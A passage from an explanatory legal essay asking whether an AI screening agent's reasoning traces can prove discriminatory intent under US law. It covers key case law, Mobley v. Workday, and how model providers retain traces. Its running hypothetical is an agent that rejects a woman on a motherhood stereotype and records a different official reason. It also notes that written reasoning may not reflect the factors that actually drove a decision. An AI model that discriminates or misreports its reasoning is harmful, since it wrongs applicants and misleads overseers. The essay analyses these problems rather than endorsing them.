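# Does a language model agent's visible reasoning count as evidence of discriminatory intent?

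## What does discrimination law ask about reasons, and what does an agent write down?

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and public bodies from treating people worse because of protected traits such as race, sex, age and disability. Much of this law depends on why someone made a decision. Nobody can observe a motive directly, so over the past half century US courts have worked out which remarks, documents and patterns of behaviour can serve as evidence of one.

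Firms and public bodies now use language model agents, which run on the same kind of system as ChatGPT or Claude, to make or prepare some of these decisions. The agents screen job applicants, service loans and choose whom to dismiss. Many of them write ordinary sentences as they work, and the sentences often look like reasons. Whether these sentences can count as evidence of discriminatory intent depends partly on legal rules developed for human motives, and partly on what kind of text the agent wrote and who has a copy.

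### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. A warehouse manager commits it if he turns down a woman because he thinks women cannot lift heavy boxes. US law also calls this intentional discrimination, but the intent need not be hostile. The manager is just as liable if he wants to protect her from a back injury.

A disparate impact claim does not require such a motive. It arises when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Alabama once required its prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. The rule did not mention sex, but the two minimums together excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court found that the state had not shown any link between these requirements and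 the job.

Showing a disproportionate result is only the first step in a disparate impact case. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the next steps in an employment claim. Once the worker shows the disproportion, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An employer that does so can still lose if it refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have met the same need. Private claimants can still bring disparate impact cases, though in April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give them low priority.

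Which statute applies depends on the decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main statute for credit, and the Fair Housing Act is the main one for housing. Public bodies must also obey the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution, which the Supreme Court has read as barring, in effect, only intentional discrimination.

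None of these statutes exempts software. In June 2022 the US Attorney in Manhattan sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the company had "intentionally discriminated on the basis of race" in designing and using the algorithms that chose which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. Meta soon agreed to add a second system that rebalances who sees the advertisements.

### How claimants prove intent

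Sometimes the decision-maker puts the motive in writing. For example, a hiring manager might email a colleague that he will not hire a mother of small children, then reject one the same afternoon. Courts call such a statement direct evidence because a jury that believes he wrote it can find the motive without further inference. Judges keep this category narrow, and a remark counts for much less if it was made months earlier, was about something else, or came from someone who had no part in the decision.

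Few managers write such emails. Most claimants have to argue from circumstances, and the usual route is the one that the Supreme Court laid down in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic, had lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer in a round of layoffs. He then joined protests against the company's treatment of Black workers, including one in which stopped cars blocked the roads to the plant. When he applied for a new opening the company turned him down and cited the protest. The Court divided the dispute into three steps:

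1. The claimant makes a first showing, known as a prima facie case. In a hiring dispute he typically shows that he has the protected trait, that he applied for an open job and had the qualifications, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people like him.
2. The employer gives a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason. It has to produce some evidence for the reason, but does not have to persuade anyone that it is true.
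3. The claimant tries to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that is not the real one.

In Green's case, the Court thought it especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done comparable things. Other claimants point to evidence that the employer changed its explanation or ignored its own procedures. A jury that disbelieves the employer's reason may infer discrimination, but it doesn't have to. The claimant bears the burden of persuasion throughout.

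An agent's text could matter in either kind of case. A sentence about an applicant's sex might serve as direct evidence. Text that mentions no protected trait could still help a claimant at the pretext step. For example, the employer might tell the court that she lacked spreadsheet experience, when the agent discussed only her address in its working notes.

Proof that a trait played a part in a decision doesn't establish how much it mattered. A manager might score applications, take five points off women's scores, and interview everyone who still has 70 or more. A woman who would otherwise score 72 gets 67 and is rejected. Her sex is a but-for cause of the rejection, a factor without which the decision would have been different. A woman who would otherwise score 60 gets 55, but she would have been rejected anyway. For her, sex is only a motivating factor, meaning that it played some part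 in the decision but other reasons were enough to produce the same result.

Title VII treats both women as victims of discrimination, because Congress amended it in 1991 to make a motivating factor enough for liability. But if the employer proves that it would have rejected the second woman anyway, a court can declare the violation and award lawyers' fees, but cannot award her damages or order the employer to hire her. Age claims are harder to prove, because the Supreme Court held in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) that workers suing under the age statute must prove but-for causation. Age need not be the only reason, since one decision can have several but-for causes.

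Causation is harder to identify in software than in the case of the point-scoring manager. In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) observe that most of these laws forbid decisions made "because of" a protected trait, but judges and policymakers often do not know what would indicate causation in an algorithm. Their example is a federal proposal to shield housing algorithms that use neither a protected trait nor a close proxy for one. They point out that, statistically, leaving out the variable does not rule out a causal connection. This matters when a language model reads a CV, which may contain a first name, a women's college and a period of maternity leave without listing the applicant's sex.

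### What a language model agent is

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a piece of writing. An agent is a language model connected to software tools that open files, search databases, send messages or update records. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues until it finishes the task. An agent that screens job applications might open an application, compare it with the job advertisement, look up an unfamiliar employer, record a score and send a rejection.

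Three organisations are usually involved in running such an agent. The deployer is the employer, lender or public body that uses it to make decisions. The vendor sells the deployer the screening product. The model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains and serves the language model inside the product. Some deployers build their own tools instead of buying from a vendor. Each organisation may hold a different part of the written record, which can contain four kinds of text.

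A **reasoning trace**, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a model writes while working towards a decision. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, describes the model restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping approaches that fail. OpenAI says its models' traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

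It can also be missing. Anthropic's models can skip the reasoning on a request that they treat as simple. OpenAI suggests switching reasoning off, on the models that allow it, for quick jobs such as classification, and a first pass over a thousand applications is more or less a classification job. (Its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, do not accept that setting.)

Deployers who use the large American providers do not normally see the trace. OpenAI does not expose it, and Anthropic has no setting that returns it. Either company can send the customer's software an encrypted copy, which the software sends back with the next request so that the model can continue its reasoning. The customer cannot read this copy, but Anthropic's servers can decrypt it. A deployer that saves everything may therefore have the complete reasoning behind a rejection in its own files, in a form that only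 the provider can open.

Other arrangements let the deployer see the trace. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the Chinese developer returns the chain of thought to the customer in a separate field next to the answer. A deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can read and keep whatever the model writes.

Instead of the trace, the American providers offer a **reasoning summary**, a shortened or rewritten version of it. OpenAI supplies the summary only if the customer asks, as does Anthropic on its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, describes the same arrangement: the final output by default, a summary if the customer turns it on, and an encrypted record of the reasoning.

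Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary than the one that did the reasoning. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, but a discrimination dispute can depend on a single phrase, which a summary may drop or reword. Customers can at least tell how much is missing, because OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens behind each answer and Anthropic bills for the full reasoning rather than the summary.

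**The stated rationale.** An agent can also explain its decision, either at the time or afterward, as part of its ordinary output. The deployer sees this text and can keep it indefinitely. Of the four kinds of text, it is the most likely to reach the person affected by the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused borrowers a right to specific reasons. Rejected job applicants in the United States generally have no such right, so an employer may ask the agent for a rationale only for its own files.

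The stated rationale that a model enters in a box marked "explain your decision" is an explanation written for a reader, not a copy of the trace. Anthropic warns that several of its current models may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

The **log of actions** lists which tools the agent used, with what inputs, what they returned, and what the agent finally did. The software around the model carries out most of these actions, so the deployer or the vendor can record them without the provider's help. A log can establish that an agent searched for an applicant's social media profile before scoring her, but not why it did so.

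The categories are sometimes hard to tell apart. Some Anthropic models write short progress updates between actions for the person watching the agent. By default, these updates come back empty, like the reasoning. If the customer asks for summaries, the updates arrive in the same format as summaries of the reasoning, and the customer's software cannot distinguish them. Someone who reads the saved file later might mistake a status message for a private thought.

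How long the provider keeps its own copy depends on the product and the contract. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, stores responses from its main interface for at least 30 days by default, and keeps the saved state of some agent products until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except for its Fable and Mythos models, which require 30-day retention. Anthropic's help page *How long do you store my organization’s data?* instead says that the company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions.

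Transcripts from Anthropic's managed agents last until the customer deletes them. Transcripts of sessions that staff run on their own computers, in apps such as Cowork, last six years unless the organisation sets another period. Both companies also offer approved customers zero data retention, which means the provider stores none of this content after returning the answer, for the features covered. Two employers could therefore use the same model to assess the same application, and one would have years of transcripts while the other had only what it chose to save.

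### The career gap

Suppose a company uses a screening agent to sort applications for an analyst's job. The agent rejects a woman who meets the advertised requirements but whose CV shows a recent career gap. Its reasoning trace includes the remark that the gap "may mean she is starting a family". The only reason given in her file is a lack of recent experience. The company's model returns its full trace, so the remark is in the model's own words and not a summariser's.

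A career gap can lead to either kind of claim. If the company rejected everyone with a gap of more than six months, the rule would be neutral but would probably exclude more women than men, and the applicant could challenge it as disparate impact. If the agent rejected her because the gap suggested motherhood, and would have overlooked the same gap in a man's CV, she has a claim of disparate treatment. The Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), where a company refused to consider women with pre-school children but hired men who had them. The Court held that Title VII does not permit one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers. In the applicant's file, the trace is the only document that points towards disparate treatment.

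The agent's reasoning looks much like a manager's handwritten note. It dates from the moment of decision, concerns this applicant, and comes from whatever made the decision. It links a woman's employment gap to children, a familiar stereotype, and it differs from the official reason. If a manager had written it, the applicant's lawyer would offer it as direct evidence of discrimination or, failing that, as evidence of pretext. The employer could respond that "may mean" is speculation and that the manager didn't write that he rejected her for that reason.

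A manager's note is evidence about the manager, but it is harder to say whose motive an agent's written reasoning could reveal. Xiang and Raji regard intent as an inherently human characteristic that an algorithm cannot have by itself. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter finds no obvious human whose intent could be considered instead. The candidates include the people whose past decisions fill the training data, the developers who built and tested the system, and the users.

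The remark may also have had nothing to do with the rejection. Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it reports the factors that actually affected a decision, and experiments have found that faithfulness varies. The model might have mentioned the possibility of a family without giving it any weight. It might also have marked down women with career gaps in hundreds of other applications without writing anything about families.

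Managers cannot reliably report their own motives either. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) draws on decades of psychology to argue that people often do not know why they chose as they did, and construct their reasons afterwards. Discrimination law has always worked with evidence this unreliable, so the fact that a trace may mislead does not by itself set it apart from a manager's note.

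Unlike a person's decision, an agent's decision can be run again. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that one can test how an algorithm's decision would have differed if a particular feature of the applicant had changed, a question no one can meaningfully put to a human being. Here that would mean submitting the same CV, gap included, under a man's name. They had in mind algorithms that predict a score from data, and they insisted that the test works only if someone has kept the components and the records. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same CV can produce a different trace, and occasionally a different decision, on a second run. Users cannot change the settings that control this randomness in Anthropic's current models. A fair test of the career-gap rejection would therefore need many runs under each name.

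## If a model has no legal mind, whose intent could its reasoning prove?

Nobody can sue a language model, because the law does not recognise it as a person. The woman with the career gap would have to sue the employer that deployed the screening agent, the vendor that sold it, or possibly the provider of the underlying model. But the remark about starting a family came from the model, and perhaps nobody at any of these companies ever had that thought.

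The law already draws on the motives of people it does not hold liable. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that workers cannot sue individual supervisors under Title VII, but a supervisor's motive can still decide the case against the employer. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) makes a similar separation for AI. It proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker, in its summary of the argument, lists developers, deployers, integrators and users among those who might then be held responsible for the conduct.

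A supervisor, however, has a motive that a court can pass on to the employer. It is much less clear that a model does.

### The view that machines cannot intend

*Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems "lack any intent to discriminate" and that the intent standard becomes "unworkable, if not incoherent" when courts apply it to them. Its example is a lender's model that predicts default without being given applicants' race. The model learns that people who use certain shops or live in certain neighbourhoods default more often, and because those facts partly track race, the result is a racial disparity that nobody chose.

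Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, agrees that the algorithm is a statistical process with no intent. Instead of asking about purpose, he would presume discrimination whenever the information a system's classifications reveal about people's protected traits exceeds a numerical threshold.

Banks and colleagues say that complex systems are hard to explain in a way that would let a court infer a human's intent. This part of the argument is weaker for a screening agent, which writes out its reasoning, than for the lender's model, which does not. Any juror could understand the explanation "May mean she is starting a family," whether or not it is the true one. But even a juror who believed it would learn only how the model treated the gap, not what the employer wanted.

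Swisher accepts that the people who develop or run a system may intend to discriminate even though the software cannot. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company settled the next year for $365,000.

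With a language model, the equivalent would be an instruction, perhaps to prefer candidates who are unlikely to take long leave. The agent might repeat that instruction in its trace before applying it to the woman's CV. The trace would then be good evidence of the intent of whoever wrote the instruction. That could be the employer, or the vendor if the instruction came with the product.

Without such an instruction, Banks and colleagues would rely on disparate impact, though they admit that its legal basis is weakening. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate impact liability. These opinions do not bind courts, but if courts came to agree, a borrower refused by a lending agent would have no claim under that Act without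 proof of intent. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a Title VII claimant already needs to show intentional discrimination to get compensatory and punitive damages.

### Treating the machine as if it intended

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, also think that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. They would therefore change the legal test, because otherwise companies could escape any rule that depends on intent by handing the work to software.

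Ayres and Balkin point out that the law already has two ways to handle missing intentions. Courts can ascribe an intention, as they do when a person acts knowing that injury is substantially certain and is treated as having intended it, whatever he wanted. They can also ignore intentions and judge whether people behaved reasonably, as in negligence law. Ayres and Balkin want courts to do both, by presuming that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions and by holding the people who design, maintain and use the programs to a standard of reasonable care.

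Their argument depends on why the law uses subjective tests. A public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, because an easier test would deter people from public debate. A program cannot be deterred by fear and has no liberty to protect.

Ayres and Balkin develop this presumption for defamation and copyright. In discrimination law, presuming that an agent intends whatever it foreseeably causes would turn almost any neutral rule with a lopsided result into intentional discrimination, erasing the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. For example, an agent that marks down career gaps will foreseeably reject more women than men. The Supreme Court has refused to treat foreseeability alone as discriminatory intent when the decision-makers are human.

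The reasonable-care standard fits better, but it makes the trace evidence of whether the employer was careful, rather than of anyone's motive. The remark about starting a family shows that the files contained a warning, which an employer that sampled them might have found. Outside harassment cases, though, Title VII has no general claim for careless discrimination, so Congress would probably have to create one.

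Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, stay closer to existing law by using a system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. They treat what the system optimises for as a proxy for intent, what it can predict as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of how careful its makers were. Evidence of intent might come from the reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour during training, or from the examples a company used to fine-tune it. Rewarding a system for getting around copyright protection is direct evidence that the developer meant it to infringe. An instruction to maximise engagement whatever the consequences might show only recklessness or negligence.

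This works well when somebody wrote the objectionable goal down. It is less useful for Workday's hiring software, which is the subject of the main American lawsuit in this area. Mukherjee and Chang describe the software's goal as ranking candidates by their similarity to people who succeeded in the past, which becomes a stand-in for protected traits if past hiring was biased. That is evidence of a product likely to cause unequal results, even if nobody at Workday wanted them.

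Reasoning traces would fit more naturally as evidence of foresight. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a system's logged warnings can show what a reasonable company with the same tool would have foreseen. The career-gap trace could therefore help prove what the employer should have known, but that falls short of proving what it intended.

### Agency law and the companies behind the agent

A corporation has no mind either, so courts find its intent in the people who act for it, usually through vicarious liability, which makes employers legally responsible for wrongs their workers commit on the job. The rule is strict for hiring and firing. Under *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (1998), when a supervisor uses the company's authority to fire a woman because of her sex, the firing counts as the company's own act, even if company policy forbade it.

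A screening agent does not fit the supervisor's role, even though both are called agents. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain why in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. In law, agency is a relationship to which both sides consent, and software cannot consent. The law also disciplines human agents with the threat of liability, which does not deter software. Desai and Riedl treat AI agents as tools and use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent. Mukherjee and Chang also conclude that an AI system cannot be a true legal agent. They note that it is property under current law and that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against granting it personhood.

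If the agent is a tool, a company that uses it to reject applicants has itself rejected them. But a tool has no motive, so the employer is responsible for the rejection, though not necessarily for the reason behind it. If a human recruiter had written the note about starting a family, a court could treat the recruiter's motive as the company's, but it might not do so when a model writes the same words. Ayres and Balkin object to results like this, arguing that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. It seems hard to justify taking away the applicant's best evidence because the employer automated the recruiter's job.

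In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) avoids the consent problem by treating the vendor as the legal agent, since a company can consent to a contract. (This is not the Chang who co-wrote *Operational Agency*.) Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer, and Chang argues that courts must give that phrase its ordinary common-law meaning.

The main objection is that an employer cannot control an agent whose scoring rules it cannot see. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. The employer can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override individual decisions. Whether the vendor is an agent then depends on how much its software influences hiring decisions. A vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before any human sees them or makes recommendations that recruiters almost never override,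 but not if it only supplies a database of candidates.

California has adopted a version of this theory. Its October 2025 regulations define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, even if they use an automated decision system to do it.

The model provider is harder to hold liable. Chang would exclude a company that publishes a model for employers to run themselves, because no one has delegated anything to it. The answer is less clear for a provider that runs the model behind a vendor's product, because its model reads the CVs but the provider may not know that anyone is using it to hire.

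This theory makes the vendor liable for what its software does, which is enough for a disparate impact claim by the woman with the career gap. To win on disparate treatment, she would still have to prove a discriminatory purpose.

### The cat's paw

Many employers have a person make the final decision. Suppose a recruiter sees only the agent's score and the words "lack of recent experience", and rejects the applicant in good faith. Discrimination law has a doctrine, called the cat's paw, for bias that influences a decision through an unbiased decision-maker. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire.

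The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had violated it. The hospital's head of human resources, who had no grudge against him, relied on the report, looked through his file and fired him.

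Staub sued under a statute that protects service members and, like Title VII, asks whether the forbidden reason was a motivating factor. The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if three things are true:

- a supervisor does something out of unlawful bias;
- the supervisor intends it to lead to a dismissal or similar penalty;
- it is a proximate cause of that penalty, meaning that the link between the two is not too remote.

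The review of Staub's file did not automatically protect the hospital.

Chang cites *Staub* for the point that an earlier, biased step can still cause the result when a human makes the final decision. This applies easily to software, because an agent's low score can lead to a rejection as directly as a supervisor's report. But Staub's supervisors were also biased and wanted him fired, and those conditions are harder for software to meet.

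Justice Scalia's opinion for the Court also considered an unbiased manager who acts partly on a report without knowing that it resulted from discrimination. He wrote that discrimination might then be a causal factor in the dismissal, but that it would be a stretch to call it a motivating one. The Court overcame this problem by relying on the supervisors' own intent to cause the dismissal.

A recruiter who trusts a model's score closely resembles Scalia's unbiased manager. The applicant could offer the trace as proof of the motive the recruiter lacks. But a court would first have to accept that the trace reveals a motive belonging to the model, which Banks and colleagues deny. *Staub* also left open whether a co-worker's bias would be enough to make the employer liable, and a court might be more hesitant about a program's.

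If the recruiter had read the remark in the trace and rejected the applicant because of it, however, the motive would be hers, and the employer would be liable in the ordinary way. The trace would then be evidence of what information was available to her, and a log showing that she opened it might be just as important.

### Knowing about the bias and carrying on

Some companies will read the reasoning traces they keep. Suppose an audit in March finds the remark about starting a family in hundreds of women's files, and the employer continues to use the agent all summer. The Supreme Court has required more than that to prove discriminatory intent, though many people would call the employer's conduct intentional.

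Helen Feeney, a civil servant in Massachusetts, kept losing posts to men with lower exam scores. The state ranked qualifying veterans above everyone else, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the preference, although the legislature must have known how the preference would affect women. The Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a course of action at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" that effect.

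*Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts have applied its reasoning to Title VII. In *AFSCME v. Washington* (1985), the state had commissioned a study that found state jobs held mostly by women paid about 20% less than state jobs of comparable worth held mostly by men. The state kept paying market rates, and the Ninth Circuit found no intentional discrimination.

*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* applies the same reasoning to a CV-screening tool that Amazon built but did not use. In 2015 the company discovered that the tool penalised women. According to the chapter, if Amazon had used it anyway, this knowledge would have weakened a business necessity defence, because the obvious alternative was to adjust the tool. But the knowledge would not have turned an accidental bias into intentional discrimination under the Constitution.

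The woman with the career gap could try to distinguish these cases. Massachusetts and Washington each applied one rule to everybody, and women did worse under it, whereas an agent that forgives a gap in a man's CV but not in a woman's applies two rules. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department took larger pension contributions from women because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court found discrimination even though the department had no hostility towards women and its statistics were correct. An employer that knows its agent treats women's gaps differently and keeps it running is arguably closer to *Manhart* than to *Feeney*.

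For this argument, she would need to show that someone at the company knew about the unequal treatment, not just about unequal results. A trace that a manager had read would help, but it might not be enough, because a remark about one woman's family plans does not show how the agent treated men with the same gap.

An employer is generally liable for harassment by a worker's colleagues if it knew, or should have known, about the harassment and did not stop it. Many courts apply this rule to harassment by customers, who do not work for the employer. A claimant might compare the screening agent to a customer, but the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected the rule for customers in *Bivens v. Zep* (2025) and required the employer itself to intend the harassment.

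### Does "because of" need a state of mind?

All these routes assume that a disparate treatment claim depends on somebody's motive, a word that the central provision of Title VII does not use. The provision forbids an employer to reject a person "because of" her sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that the statute protects gay and transgender workers, the Supreme Court read that phrase as a test of causation. Under that test, sex is a but-for cause if changing the employee's sex would have changed the employer's choice.

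Rerunning the career-gap CV under a man's name amounts to the same test, and a consistent difference in the results would be strong evidence of but-for causation. If causation were enough, the applicant would not need to prove anyone's intent, and the trace would mainly be useful as a reason to run the test.

*Bostock* does not clearly go that far. Justice Gorsuch wrote about an employer that "intentionally relies in part" on an employee's sex, and he repeated the established rule that disparate treatment claims require an intentional difference in treatment. He then restated intentional reliance as the change-of-sex test, as though the two were the same. They nearly are for most human decisions, since a manager who would have chosen differently for a man usually knows that the applicant is a woman. They can differ for an agent, because its decision can depend on sex without anyone at the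 company knowing.

The word "intentionally" may not add much, since the employer need not be hostile and does not always have to know the trait of the person it rejects. Gorsuch imagined an application form with a single box to tick for anyone who is either Black or Catholic. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box would violate the statute even if it avoided learning more about them.

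But it did decide to reject people who ticked the box. An employer that switches on a screening agent has decided to rely on the agent, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has decided to rely on sex. Scalia's distinction between causal and motivating factors also counts against a test of pure causation. A court following these precedents would probably require more than causation, though knowledge that the agent was treating men and women differently might be enough. British and European Union law on direct discrimination requires less.

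### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, filed in February 2023, has taken these questions furthest in the American courts. Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. He says they all rejected him, often within minutes and sometimes by emails sent at two in the morning. He sued Workday but none of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

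Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to try again. According to the law firm Proskauer's account of the ruling, *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.’s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action*, she found that his claim of intentional discrimination did not allege enough about whether he had disclosed his protected traits to Workday or about his qualifications for the jobs.

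The court also sent the lawyers written questions. Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes one about a vendor that knowingly sells a service that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The court asked whether anyone would be liable, since the employers might not know what the service was doing and the vendor would not be the applicants' employer.

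In a July 2024 order, Judge Lin let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination under Title VII, the age discrimination statute and section 1981, a Reconstruction-era law against racial discrimination in contracts. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she dismissed them without leave to amend, so Mobley could not simply rewrite them.

Accounts of her reason differ. Swisher attributes the ruling to the principle that an algorithm has no intent. The National Law Review reports that she found Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday had the necessary intent. On the second account, the ruling concerns what one complaint alleged against one company. It does not decide whether a machine can intend anything, and it leaves room for another claimant with better evidence of a vendor's purpose.

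Judge Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed. She rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that Workday was the employers' agent. On Mobley's allegations, the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but recommending some candidates and rejecting others, which is a traditional part of hiring. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet program to filter out everyone over forty, which would not make the program's maker the employer's agent. She read the discrimination statutes as drawing no distinction between delegating work to an automated agent and to a live human.

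She also thought that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation of biased training data, supported an inference that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. A reasoning trace that mentioned his age would have strengthened that inference a good deal. It would have helped less with the claims she dismissed, because it would not have shown what Workday intended. To show that, Mobley would have needed evidence such as an instruction from Workday's staff, or an internal report on traces that mentioned age and a manager's reply to it.

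In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective, a group action that other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the collective leaves out people whom employers screened only on criteria of their own choosing. For those applicants, Workday merely applied the employer's criteria, as a spreadsheet would. In July 2025 the judge extended the collective to cover features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before, despite Workday's objection that HiredScore was a separate product.

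The spreadsheet distinction will be harder to apply to language models, because an employer may state its criteria in ordinary words and leave the model to interpret them. For example, an employer might choose "recent, continuous experience" as a criterion, and the model might add its own assumption that a woman's career gap suggests she had a baby.

In January 2026 Workday challenged the age claim again. The court had relied on an earlier decision in holding that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. Workday argued that the earlier decision rested on deference to the EEOC, a kind of deference the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chang's account indicates that the court was not persuaded, because it did not think the earlier decision depended on deference. In March Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately, and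 the applicants filed a third amended complaint.

The applicants also added a claim of sex discrimination in 2026. In May the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. Three more named applicants have joined Mobley, and they are asking to run the case as a full class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November 2026, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

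## Have courts already treated machine-written reasons as evidence of motive?

In 2026, two American judges rejected the argument that ChatGPT was to blame for an incriminating piece of writing. In one case, an administrative assistant at a car-parts company testified that ChatGPT had added an unlawful reason to her account of a dismissal. In the other, lawyers for the federal government suggested that ChatGPT, not the officials who used it, had sorted humanities grants by viewpoint.

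In both cases, the users said they typed requests into ChatGPT and pasted the answers into documents. Neither case involved an agent working on its own or a reasoning trace. How far the rulings would help the woman with the career gap depends on what people do with a model's text. They may adopt it by signing it, sending it or acting on it as their own. They may request it by asking the model a question, without necessarily accepting the answer. Or they may never read it, and a screening agent can produce such unread text thousands of times a day. Most of the evidence in these two cases was both requested and adopted.

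### The dismissal at Autofit

The car-parts case came before Sharon Steckler, an administrative law judge at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to act together. According to her decision, *Autofit Inc* (2026), Daniela Melendez started at the company's Houston branch in September 2024. Autofit had hired her as an administrative assistant at $22 an hour but put her on the sales desk first. On her second or third day, a colleague who had worked there for nine years asked what she earned. The colleague had never made that much. She found the advertisement for Melendez's job and went into the office of Elham Emadi, the executive in charge of human resources. She came back saying that she supposedly did not qualify for it.

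About three weeks after Melendez started, Emadi told her own assistant, Esperanza Guevara, to dismiss Melendez. Guevara told her that someone else had filled the position and that her performance had been good.

Melendez applied for unemployment benefits, and the Texas Workforce Commission asked why she had lost her job. ADP, which supplied Autofit's human resources software, relayed the question to Autofit, and Guevara wrote the answer. She cited "serious breaches of confidentiality" and poor teamwork. She wrote that Melendez had instructions to keep sensitive information confidential, "yet she shared pay details with colleagues". ADP sent Guevara's answer to the state unchanged.

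The sentence was close to a confession, because federal labour law forbids employers to dismiss workers for discussing their pay. The test of motive resembles the one in discrimination law, although talking about pay is not a protected trait. The Board's lawyers must show that the protected activity was a substantial or motivating factor in the dismissal. The employer can then escape liability by proving that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

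Guevara gave two explanations. In a sworn statement in July 2025, she said "pay details" meant other people's sales commissions, which Melendez had supposedly taken for herself. At the hearing in March 2026, she said she had used the free version of ChatGPT to make her answer sound professional and pasted the result into the form. She said both that she did not recall reading it thoroughly and that she had not read it at all. She had kept no record of the chat and had told nobody about it until she was preparing to testify.

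Steckler did not believe that ChatGPT had added the part about pay. She asked why the program, if it had made up an example of sensitive information, had not used something else, such as trade secrets. She also relied on the change in Guevara's story, and noted that Guevara did not deny using the word "confidential" herself. Autofit's witnesses had testified that the company valued trustworthiness above all, yet it had not disciplined Guevara for her belated confession.

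The question about trade secrets is the weakest of these grounds. Language models often replace a vague phrase with a likely detail, and pay is a likely detail when an office assistant writes about sensitive information. The saved chat would have shown who mentioned pay first. But Steckler did not need to be right about this, because she added that Guevara could have read the text, noticed the inaccuracy and removed the words.

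### How Guevara's words became the company's

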